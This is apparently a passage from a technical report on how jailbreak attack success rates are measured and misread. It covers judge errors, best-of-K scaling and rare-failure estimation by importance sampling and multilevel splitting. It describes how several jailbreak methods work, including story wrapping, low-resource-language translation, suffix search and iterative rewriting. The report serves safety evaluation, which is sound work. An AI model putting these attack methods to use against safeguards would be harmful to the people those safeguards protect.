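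Going in the other direction, a best-of-K ASR of A only confines the one-shot ASR to a range:

1 − (1 − A)^(1/K) ≤ one-shot ASR ≤ A.

The lower end applies if all requests are equally hard, and the upper end if each request either always succeeds or never does. For the 41% at 100 tries, the range for a single altered request runs from 0.5% to 41%. (The formula requires independent tries with a fixed chance for each request. An attack that learns from its failures breaks this condition.)

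Hughes and colleagues found that the growth approximately follows −log(ASR) = aK^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the ASR for text after 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Feng, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on two other models in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). After 1,000 tries per request, its ASR was 93% on GPT-4.1-mini and 98% on Llama-3.1-8B according to one judge, and 89% and 88% according to another.

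They also explain the shape of the curve. If the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of requests with no success after K tries shrinks roughly as K^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. With this model and 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points. A simpler method, which treats the observed share of successes on each request as its true chance, was off by 12 points. One fault of this method is that it assigns a chance of zero to any request with no success in the first 100 tries.

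Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, doubts that the growth follows a clean power law. He separates two budgets that a single K combines, the number of altered versions of a request and the number of responses to each version, and finds that the exponent drifts as the number of versions grows. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a change from power-law to exponential growth when the attack is strong enough. Biroli argues that the exponential stage reported in earlier work could come from the limited number of requests in the test set. His experiments covered five open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt. He set the amount of noise for each model so that 1% to 5% of tries would succeed. This is reasonable for studying the shape of a curve, but it means he largely chose the one-shot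 ASR.

Whichever curve is right, it describes the requests on the list. Feng and colleagues state that their fitted values are properties of the chosen requests and the procedure, and could change if either did.

The number of tries can change which attack has the higher ASR. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random text alteration had a lower one-shot ASR than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but overtook it by the fifteenth try. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B. It compares DeepInception, which wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story, with an attack that rewrites the request repeatedly. DeepInception had an ASR of 32% with one response per goal, while rewriting had an ASR of 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When DeepInception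 got five responses and rewriting got a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's ASR rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

Fewer searches also meant fewer starting points for rewriting, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. Nguyen and colleagues ran each arrangement once, on 50 requests, and did not claim statistical significance.

### What the judge counts

The number of tries matters even with a perfect judge. For an imperfect one, Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true one-shot success rate, α, and the ASR that the tester should expect to measure:

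E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as successes. (This α has nothing to do with the exponent above.)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. The expected ASR is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second, so the second looks considerably less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second system these figures are 90% and 30%.

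When failures are rare, most of the measured rate comes from the judge's false positives. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. The expected measurement is then about 1%, or 10,000 times the true rate. Sampling from real traffic has the same problem, and a larger sample doesn't fix it. Someone has to check the flagged responses, or use a judge whose false positive rate is far below the rate they want to measure.

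Best-of-K scoring makes false positives more damaging, because every try is another chance for the judge to err. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would count 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 tries, even if no response was harmful.

Their main experiment shows how much scores from different judges can differ. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, another public collection, and scored the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third has a larger model, Qwen3-30B, rate how specific and convincing each answer is, following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

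One of the attacks translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the answers back into English. Over the three models it had 150 chances to succeed:

| Procedure | Successes out of 150 | ASR | Rank among the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 | 96.0% | first |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% | first |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 | 2.7% | last |

The researchers found that in 31 of 50 responses selected for Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal. Qwen3-30B is clearly more accurate than keyword matching on these responses.

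That doesn't make it the right judge in general. Nobody has checked its accuracy in this setting, and some of the attacks used the same model to write or select their prompts. No single procedure is always the strictest. DeepInception had no successes under the classifier and 56 out of 150 under Qwen3-30B.

Both problems, repetition and judging, appear in a follow-up. In the main experiment, when Llama 2-7B gave one response to each of the 50 unaltered requests, all three procedures counted zero successes. The researchers then collected 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. The ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier, 50% by Qwen3-30B and 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Keyword matching is also a problem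 with newer models. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports that it overestimates the ASR relative to a model judge in tests that included Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit, in which people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful. The responses came from four open models, which were given plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, by the paper's counts. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced selection of the labelled responses, four other widely used judges did little better than chance.

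The judges in the last result would presumably be much more accurate over all responses, because the sample left out everything that the first judge had marked as safe, including all the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But an attack with thousands of tries per goal needs only one false positive to count as a success, so the ASR depends heavily on the judges' accuracy on responses that look harmful. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. This criticism applies less to the figures from Hughes and colleagues, because people had reviewed the flagged responses.

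### Which requests are on the list

An ASR can also be misleading when the judge is right about a response, if complying with the request was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests that Chu's team had written to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. The requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps and another for an explanation of how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. In some categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the unaltered requests on the first try. These rates more likely reflect the content of the requests than very unsafe models.

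Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the political activities category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign materials, without giving it enough detail to do so.

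The ASR depends on which harmful requests are on the list. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of requests across categories, so an ASR of 80% for one kind of harm and 40% for another may only show that the requests in the first category were easier. Adding 50 easy requests to the list raises the ASR without changing how the model behaves for its users.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain that such a comparison would make sense if the goals for each category were sampled from the harmful requests that people send to a deployed system. The difference in ASR would then show which kind of harmful request the system complies with more often in real use. Estimating a failure rate over all traffic would still require knowing how common those requests are.

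### Converting an attack success rate into a frequency

An example with invented numbers puts these pieces together. Suppose that every try at every harmful goal succeeds with probability 0.006, and that the judge is perfect. An attacker who makes 392 tries at a goal, the number used in Generation Exploitation, gets at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − 0.006)^392 ≈ 0.91.

A benchmark with that budget would report an ASR of 91%. Now suppose that one conversation in 10,000 on some service is an attack, and that each conversation contains a single try. Attacks then cause harmful responses in

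1/10,000 × 0.006 = 6 × 10⁻⁷

of all conversations, or about one in 1.7 million. This figure leaves out failures in ordinary conversations, which the benchmark doesn't test.

The frequency doesn't depend on how the tries are distributed among attackers. They could come from many people who each try once, or from a few who each open 392 conversations. It does depend on how common attacks are:

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Tries per attacker | Attackers who succeed | Conversations with a harmful response to an attack |
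|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.6% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 392 | 91% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.6% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 392 | 91% | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The first two services fail equally often, but the first would report an ASR of 0.6% and the second 91%. The failure frequencies of the last two differ by a factor of 10,000, and the service with the lower ASR fails more often. The company running the second service could truthfully announce either that 91% of attackers succeed or that attacks cause a harmful response in fewer than one conversation in a million.

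Real data would be messier because goals differ in difficulty, attackers give up or change tactics, and judges err. The calculation would be more accurate with better data on these factors, but it would still require the share of conversations that are attacks, which no benchmark measures.

### Papers that read an attack success rate as risk

Published work sometimes skips this step. Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that testing with one or a few tries "underestimates real-world risk". They later call the ASR at large budgets "a more faithful and critical measure of operational risk than ASR@1", where ASR@1 is the one-shot figure. This is right for a persistent attacker with one of the 159 goals on the list. But the operational risk of a service also depends on how many such attackers it has and what they want, and the calculation includes neither. Between the first and second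 rows of the table above, the ASR rises from 0.6% to 91%, while the frequency of harmful responses stays the same.

Chu and colleagues stress that jailbreaks for political activities had an attack success rate above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category, "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition". They treat the rate as a measure of how poorly the models follow OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading because only one of the ten requests in the category clearly asked for something the policy forbade.

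Both papers treat the result of an attack procedure as if it were a general property of the model or the service. Neither claims outright that a model fails in 80% or 90% of ordinary conversations, but a reader who sees only the percentage could easily conclude that it does.

### What an attack success rate is good for

The ASR is still useful. When the goals, budget, judge and attack are fixed, it estimates the probability that this attacker reaches a goal of this kind. A developer who runs the same benchmark before and after changing a model can learn whether the change made the attack harder. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the judge's error rates should be similar in both tests, which may not be the case if the new model refuses in a different style. For someone worried about a determined attacker, best-of-10,000 may be the right quantity, because such an attacker doesn't care how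 many tries fail.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of success against the number of tries instead of a single percentage. Two models could have the same ASR at 100 tries but different curves. One model's curve might start near zero and climb slowly because the model rarely fails on any one response but eventually fails when an attacker keeps trying. The other's might start at 50% and stay flat because that model reliably complies with half of the requests.

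Much red teaming doesn't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt work that looks for an "existence proof", meaning an example of bad behavior that nobody knew the model could produce. They note that Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can help prepare for automated, quantitative tests. If a model gives working instructions for a poison even once, its developer has learned something important, whether it took three tries or 30,000. The judge's error rate also matters less, since a person can read the one response and check whether the judge classified it correctly.

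## Experiments with known true probabilities: turning an attack search into an estimate

A developer can still use a search to help estimate a failure rate. The search finds failures quickly but doesn't account for how often each failing input would occur in use. Importance sampling adds that information. The developer draws inputs from a proposal distribution, which is altered to make failures common, and then weights each draw to correct for the alteration.

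It is hard to check how well this works on a deployed model, because nobody knows the model's true failure rate. A few researchers have therefore tested estimators on models so small that they could run billions of random samples and find the true probabilities by counting.

### Giving each failure its natural weight

Let D(x) be the probability of input x in use, as before, and let q(x) be its probability under the proposal distribution. To keep things simple, suppose the model always picks the most probable token, and let f(x) be 1 if x fails and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing every term of the failure rate by q(x) changes nothing:

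failure rate = Σ D(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. The tester can therefore draw inputs from q, count each failing input as D(x)/q(x) of a failure and the others as zero, and take the average. If q makes a failing input a million times more likely than it is in use, that input counts as a millionth of a failure. Papers usually write p(x) for D(x), which makes the weight p(x)/q(x).

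Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs from a proposal distribution, and 400 of them fail, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶. The estimate is

(400 × 10⁻⁶) / 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁷.

The hit rate, the share of draws that fail, is 0.4, which is a million times the true failure rate. The weighted estimate has a relative standard error of about 4%, and naive sampling would need about 1.7 billion draws to match that.

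### Failures that the proposal distribution misses

The calculation is only valid if q(x) is above zero for every failing input that can occur in use. Suppose the same model also fails on other inputs, of a different kind, with a total natural probability of 10⁻⁵, and the proposal distribution never produces them. The true failure rate is then 1.04 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ is too low by a factor of 26.

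The 1,000 draws do not reveal the error. The usual 95% interval would run from 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, because it reflects only the variation among inputs that the proposal distribution produces. Checking the weights of all the draws, failing or not, would not help either. The weights should average 1 if the proposal distribution covers everything that D covers, but the missing inputs would lower that average by only 0.00001, far too little to notice.

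A proposal distribution that very rarely produces the missing inputs is not much better. Suppose it produces them with a total probability of one in a million, so that each has a weight of 10. About 999 runs in 1,000 would include none of them and give the same low estimate. The remaining run would include one and give an estimate of about 0.01, nearly a thousand times too high. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is right, but a tester usually has only one run.

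In this example, the tester could find the problem by also sampling from D. About 300,000 random draws would include at least one of the missing failures with 95% probability. If the missing failures were as rare as one in a billion, this check would also require too many draws to be practical.

### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton, who first formalized this estimation problem for language models in 2024, built a benchmark that makes such errors visible. They used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. For each model and each of eight input distributions, they looked for tokens whose probability of being the model's top choice was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They picked 256 of these tokens at random as targets for each distribution, or used all of them if there were fewer. A "failure" here means that the model's top choice is the target token. The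 true probabilities come from the 2³² random samples described earlier.

Each estimator had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model per target. With that budget, naive sampling would find a target of probability 10⁻⁵ about half the time and a target of probability 10⁻⁹ about once in 15,000 full-budget attempts. The researchers developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test, and the results were similar on both halves.

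Two of their estimators use importance sampling. For each position in the input, the simpler one computes how much each possible token raises the target's score, averaged over many inputs, and gives higher probability to tokens that raise it more. It samples each position independently, so the tester can calculate q(x) by multiplying one probability per position. But it can't favor particular combinations of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end of the input, even if the target is likely only when they occur together.

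### Rebuilding Greedy Coordinate Gradient as a random walk

The other importance sampling estimator is a rebuilt version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search for jailbreak suffixes. The original search can't supply weights, because nobody knows how probable it was to end at the suffix it found. Wu and Hilton started from the other end and first wrote down the proposal distribution they wanted:

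q(x) = D(x) · exp(M(x)/T) / Z.

M(x) is the model's logit for the target token, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. T is a positive number that the researchers choose, and Z is the constant that makes q's probabilities add up to 1. An input is likely under q if it is fairly likely under D and gives the target a high logit. When T is large, q is almost the same as D, but as T gets smaller, q concentrates on the inputs with the highest logits.

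It isn't practical to draw from this q directly, because Z is a sum over all possible inputs. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard tool in statistics, avoids the problem with a random walk that visits each input in proportion to q(x) in the long run. In Wu and Hilton's version, the walk works like this:

1. Start from a random input from D.
2. Choose one position in the input at random.
3. Compute the gradient of the target's logit for every possible replacement token at that position.
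4. Draw a replacement at random, with probability proportional to the token's probability under D times exp(gradient/T).
5. Run the model on the changed input, and either accept the change or keep the old input, according to the rule below.
6. Repeat from step 2. Throw away the early part of the walk and treat the rest as draws from q.

If x is the current input and x′ the changed one, the walk accepts the change with probability A, or always if A is above 1, where

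A = [q(x′) · φ(x | x′)] / [q(x) · φ(x′ | x)].

Here φ(x′ | x) is the probability that steps 2 to 4 suggest x′ when the walk is at x. Z appears in both q(x′) and q(x), so it cancels and nobody has to compute it. (Statisticians call φ a proposal distribution too. In this report, the term always means q.)

Step 3 uses the gradient as Greedy Coordinate Gradient does, but much of the rest is new. The original search ignores D and keeps the best replacement in each round, whereas the random walk takes D into account and sometimes accepts a worse input. The acceptance rule compares the probability of each step with that of the reverse step, so the walk visits inputs in known proportions. If the walk always moved to the best candidate, it would collect high-scoring inputs in proportions that nobody could calculate.

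With q defined, the weight is

D(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M(x)/T).

The researchers estimate Z from the same samples, using the fact that the weights must average 1. The final estimate is then the failing samples' share of the total weight:

estimate = [sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over failing samples] / [sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over all samples].

Failing inputs tend to have high target logits, so they get small weights. With T = 1, an input whose logit is 10 higher than another's has a weight about 22,000 times smaller. (The last line of the paper's pseudocode turns this weight upside down, but the formula in its text is correct.)

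A hit rate is not a failure rate, because a tester could change the hit rate by changing T while the model and its failure rate stayed the same. Lowering T generally makes more of the samples fail, and it lowers the weights of the failing samples to match.

### How large the errors were

Wu and Hilton score each estimate by the ratio R of the true probability to the estimated one:

error = R − ln R − 1.

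A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the score penalizes underestimates more heavily. The table gives the average error over the eight distributions. Two of the methods in it extrapolate from the model's activations or logits on ordinary random inputs instead of searching.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
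| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference (extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row is a substitute for naive sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. Both importance sampling methods clearly beat it, and the random walk was the best method on the two larger models. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which the method that treats each position separately can't capture.

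Even the best estimates were rough. An estimate would score 1.48 if it were 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The appendix also gives the squared error of the logarithm, which is easier to interpret. By that measure, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5 on the 4-layer model, compared with about 14 for the best single guess.

The error also varied between distributions. On the 4-layer model, the random walk had an error of 0.55 for prompts built on the pattern "A for … R for … C for …", with random words in the gaps. For hexadecimal strings its error was 2.08, not much better than the 2.48 for the best single guess. A tester with a new distribution would not know in advance how large the error would be.

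The scores make the methods look better than they are. The methods often returned an estimate of zero, which makes the error infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with a formula, ax^c + b, and chose a, b and c to minimise the error against the true probabilities. To limit overfitting, they scored each target using values fitted to the other targets. But a tester who doesn't know any of the true probabilities can't make this adjustment.

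They also had to choose T, so they tried nine values on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. This is fairer, because a tester could measure probabilities of this size by naive sampling. The random walk also used more computation than the nominal budget. It ran the model on about 98,000 inputs per target, discarded the first third, and required gradients.

### What an attack needs before it can give an estimate

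Wu and Hilton claim that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling estimator if we can compute the ratios D(x)/q(x). This follows from the identity above, as long as the method can reach every kind of failure that matters. But most attack tools, as people normally use them, don't output q(x), so we can't compute the ratios.

In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each refusal. The attacker's token probabilities give the probability of the final prompt given the conversation so far. But other conversations could have led to the same prompt, and computing q(x) directly would require adding up the probabilities of all of them. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every series of random batches that ends at the same suffix. Wu and Hilton avoided this sum only by choosing q first and designing a search to fit it.

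The ratio also requires D(x). In Wu and Hilton's experiments, D(x) is a product of known token probabilities, but there is no such formula for what users type. They suggest using the output distribution of a separate language model as D. The tester could then calculate D(x) for any text, and the resulting failure rate would apply to that model's imitation of users.

Weighting can't correct for failures that the search misses. If a search produced only optimised suffixes, with natural probabilities of around 10⁻⁶⁰, its successes would add almost nothing to the estimate after weighting. The estimate would be close to zero even if the model often failed on ordinary wording.

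Importance sampling also needs explicit examples of failing inputs. In slides for a 2025 talk, Wu and Hilton compare it to adversarial training, in which developers find such inputs and train the model on them. When failing inputs are too hard to find, as with the hash function described earlier, the estimate will be zero whatever the true probability is.

### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

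Multilevel splitting is another way to reach rare failures without losing track of D. It dates from 1951, and it replaces one very small probability with a product of moderate ones. The tester needs a score s(x) that measures how close the model came to failing on x, with failure at s(x) ≥ 0, and a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to 0. The failure rate is then

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) · Pr(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ the level before).

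If every factor is 0.1, nine factors are enough to reach 10⁻⁹. Suppose the tester works with 1,000 inputs at a time:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and score them.
2. Set the next level so that the best 100 inputs are above it, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Change each copy with a random walk that follows D but rejects any step that would take the input below the level.
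5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the surviving shares together.

The method needs no importance weights, because the random walk follows D throughout and the share of inputs that survives each level shows how much of D that level removes. Over nine rounds, the tester scores 9,000 inputs plus the steps of the random walks, which can number in the hundreds per copy. Naive sampling would need about a billion draws to see one failure.

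*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to neural networks several years before anyone applied it to language models. The paper studied image classifiers and similar networks, for which researchers usually tried to prove that no input within some range causes an error. Webb and colleagues objected that when someone finds a counterexample, the failed proof gives no idea of how robust the network is. They instead estimated the probability of an error under a stated distribution of inputs. They decided against importance sampling because it works poorly when inputs have many dimensions.

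If a network never fails, the levels keep rising without reaching 0, so the program stops when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and returns zero. When it does find failures, it produces a sample of them in roughly the proportions in which they would occur under D, which an ordinary attack doesn't do.

In *Statistically robust neural network classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021) continued this work and argued that worst-case measures are often the wrong choice for classifiers, because changes to an image may come from chance rather than an adversary.

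Splitting can also miss failures because, as ARC points out, it still has to search for failing inputs. Suppose one kind of failing input is surrounded by inputs with high scores, and another by inputs with low scores. All the copies may climb towards the first kind, and the final product will then leave out the second, even if the second is more common under D.

### Estimates of exactly zero

Parulekar and Liu reused Wu and Hilton's benchmark in 2026, with the same models and distributions, but did not adjust the estimates to fit the known answers. Both importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets because they found no input that produced the target token.

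Such a zero gives no upper bound on the failure rate because, as in a failed search, the draws may have missed a failing region that is common under D. A tester who didn't know the true probability could easily mistake the zero for evidence that failures are rare.

Parulekar and Liu propose a splitting method that works on the model's final internal activations instead of on text. They also introduce a family of error scores that stay finite when an estimate is zero. One of these treats an estimate ten times too low as about equally bad as one ten times too high. Another penalises underestimates much more heavily, and is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's score. The table gives the average errors:

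| Method | Equal costs: 1 / 2 / 4 layers | Underestimates cost more: 1 / 2 / 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

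When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting is the most accurate method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly ties with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the 2-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition performs best on all three, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might reasonably accept that bias, but someone who has to investigate every alarm would probably prefer splitting. Splitting also takes roughly 3 to 7 times as long as the importance sampling methods and 300 to 400 times as long as Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

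Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat extrapolation from activations, but Parulekar and Liu found the reverse. The results don't flatly contradict each other, because the studies differed in several ways. Parulekar and Liu dropped the adjustment that had hidden the zeros. They also fixed a bug in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and the fix improved that method's results.

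The very large errors for importance sampling are partly due to the choice of a score that heavily penalises estimates of zero. When Parulekar and Liu softened the penalty, these errors fell steeply, but the comparison between the two activation methods hardly changed. With equal compute, the version of importance sampling with separate positions had the lowest error of all four methods for the "A for …" prompts on the 2-layer model.

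The evidence that splitting outperforms Quadratic Logit Decomposition is weaker than it looks in the table. Splitting's advantage was mostly on rare targets, and the "true" probabilities of the rarest are based on only a handful of hits among the 2³² samples. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, splitting no longer had a consistent advantage under equal costs.

Working on activations avoids most of the zeros but requires assuming how activations are distributed, and the estimates can be sensitive to that assumption. In a check on 12 targets from the hexadecimal distribution, the number of estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low rose from one under the paper's default assumption to 11 when the researchers assumed a bell curve instead. The method can also count activations that no actual text would produce.

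### How far these results apply

Both studies used inputs with independent tokens, which makes D(x) easy to calculate and lets the random walk change one token without affecting the rest. In a real prompt, each word depends on the others, so most single replacements would make a plausible sentence implausible, and the walk would reject them or move very slowly.

The failures were also unusually easy to detect and search for. A model either chooses a particular token or doesn't, and the token's logit shows how close the model came to choosing it. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and a judge that returns only yes or no gives a random walk no intermediate scores to follow. The models also always chose the most probable token, so the same input always produced the same response.

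The largest model had four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold at the scale of modern models. Importance sampling already returns estimates of zero for many targets on models this small, even with inputs of at most 34 tokens and exact knowledge of D. There is therefore little reason to expect that adding weights afterwards could turn an attack on a commercial system into a reliable failure rate.

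Newer estimators handle full responses from larger models, but they hold the prompt fixed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents one related to splitting and warns that methods with a proposal distribution may fail if the definition of the failure changes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) acknowledges that the risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs. A tester would still need D to estimate that average.

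## Comparison studies: whether provoked failures resemble those that occur in ordinary use

Many of the prompts that attack searches find look nothing like what people type. A tester could restrict the search to realistic inputs, or collect hundreds of varied failures instead of one. Both changes make the results more relevant to ordinary use, but neither produces a failure rate. Defining what a representative collection of failures would look like, and measuring how much provoked failures differ from it, helps show why.

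### The distribution of natural failures

Let y be a transcript, meaning a prompt together with the model's response, and let p(y) be the probability that it occurs in use. Let S be the set of transcripts that count as failures, so that the failure rate is p(S), the total probability of S. If someone recorded all of a model's conversations and kept only the failures, those transcripts would follow the distribution

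p(y | S) = p(y) · 1[y in S] / p(S),

where 1[y in S] is 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Dividing by p(S) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier example with three classes of input, 91% of natural failures come from odd phrasings, 9% from ordinary inputs and about 8 in 10²⁵ from optimised suffixes. A suffix search finds only the last kind.

A tester could not calculate the failure rate from even a perfectly representative sample of failures, because dividing by p(S) removes it. One service could fail once in a thousand conversations and another once in a million, yet their failures could have the same distribution. Someone given 500 failure transcripts from one of them couldn't tell which service produced them. To calculate the rate, the tester would also need to know the probability of a failing transcript y in ordinary use, p(y), and its probability among failures, p(y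 | S), since p(S) = p(y) / p(y | S).

Statisticians measure the difference between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order in which one compares them. If q_S is the distribution of failures that some method produces, then

forward KL = average over natural failures of log[p(y | S) / q_S(y)],

reverse KL = average over produced failures of log[q_S(y) / p(y | S)].

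Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero if provoked failures and failures in ordinary use have the same distribution. Forward KL measures coverage and is high if the method rarely produces failures that are common in use. Reverse KL measures realism and is high if the method often produces failures that are rare in use.

Suppose half of a model's natural failures are insults and half are false claims. A method that produces only the insults, in their natural proportions, has a reverse KL of only log 2, or 0.69, because everything it produces is realistic. Its forward KL is infinite because it never produces a false claim. Suppose another method draws a natural failure half the time and otherwise returns the same bizarre transcript, which makes up 10⁻²⁴ of natural failures. Its forward KL is only 0.69, but its reverse KL is about 27.

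### A billion responses from a small model

Measuring coverage requires a sample of natural failures, which testers lack when failures are rare. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a small model and behaviors that a computer can detect instantly. They took 20 short messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had Qwen3.5-0.8B answer each one 50 million times, in at most 50 tokens. They then used simple text rules to label all one billion responses for seven behaviors, including profanity, a Chinese character, a mention of goblins and the same word three times in a row. These are mostly harmless stand-ins for unwanted behavior.

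The benchmark consists of 21 pairs of a user message and a behavior, and the behaviors' probabilities range from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The most common behavior is using a Chinese character when asked about the mascot of the Tokyo Skytree, and the rarest is mentioning ChatGPT when asked for a story about a wrestling match. Each task fixes the user's message, so p(S) is the elicitation probability of a single input.

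Each method tries to build a sampler that produces responses with the behavior in their natural proportions. A sampler with a hit rate below 10% receives the same poor score as a program that always returns the same response. Xun and colleagues compare the sampler's hits with 250 natural examples that the method hasn't seen. They cap each example's contribution to the forward KL at 50 so one missed example can't make the score infinite. They also count the inferences used to build the sampler, where one inference means generating a response, computing its probability or training on it once.

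The methods that use little compute don't train the model. Some add a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the user's message. This prompt is either a fixed request for the behavior or the best of many candidates written by another language model. Others mix several such prompts or steer the model's internal activations. The methods that use more compute train the model on examples of the behavior. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, which collects natural examples by random sampling and then trains the model to imitate them.

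The low-compute methods hardly improved beyond about 100,000 inferences and stayed far from the natural distribution. Fine-tuning mostly failed the hit-rate requirement when given few inferences, but it kept improving and caught up after about a million. The researchers also adapted five training methods from earlier work, which try to reduce compute by learning from the sampler's own output. With one small exception, none did better than fine-tuning with the same compute.

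Fine-tuning succeeds only after random sampling has found many natural examples. With a budget of about a million inferences, the median task had 304 examples to train on. A tester could estimate the probability by counting those examples, with a relative standard error of about 6%. The fine-tuned sampler may still be useful for studying what the failures look like, but building it saves no work for someone who only wants the rate.

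### What a divergence of 25 means

In one task, the prompt is a question about what "get sandbagged" means, and the target is a particular swear word that appears in about one response in 18,000. The table shows the results for several samplers. Its last column gives the number of draws needed for an accurate importance sampling estimate, which is roughly e^(forward KL) / hit rate according to a rule that Xun and colleagues cite from statistics.

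| Sampler | Hit rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on natural examples | 18% | 3.1 | 4.3 | 120 |
| Fixed instruction to swear | 17% | 16.3 | 23.1 | 70 million |
| System prompt selected for realism | 28% | 25.1 | 25.2 | 280 billion |
| System prompt selected for hit rate | 92% | 29.3 | 28.9 | 6 trillion |
| Activation steering | 20% | 50.0 | 47.3 | over 10²² |

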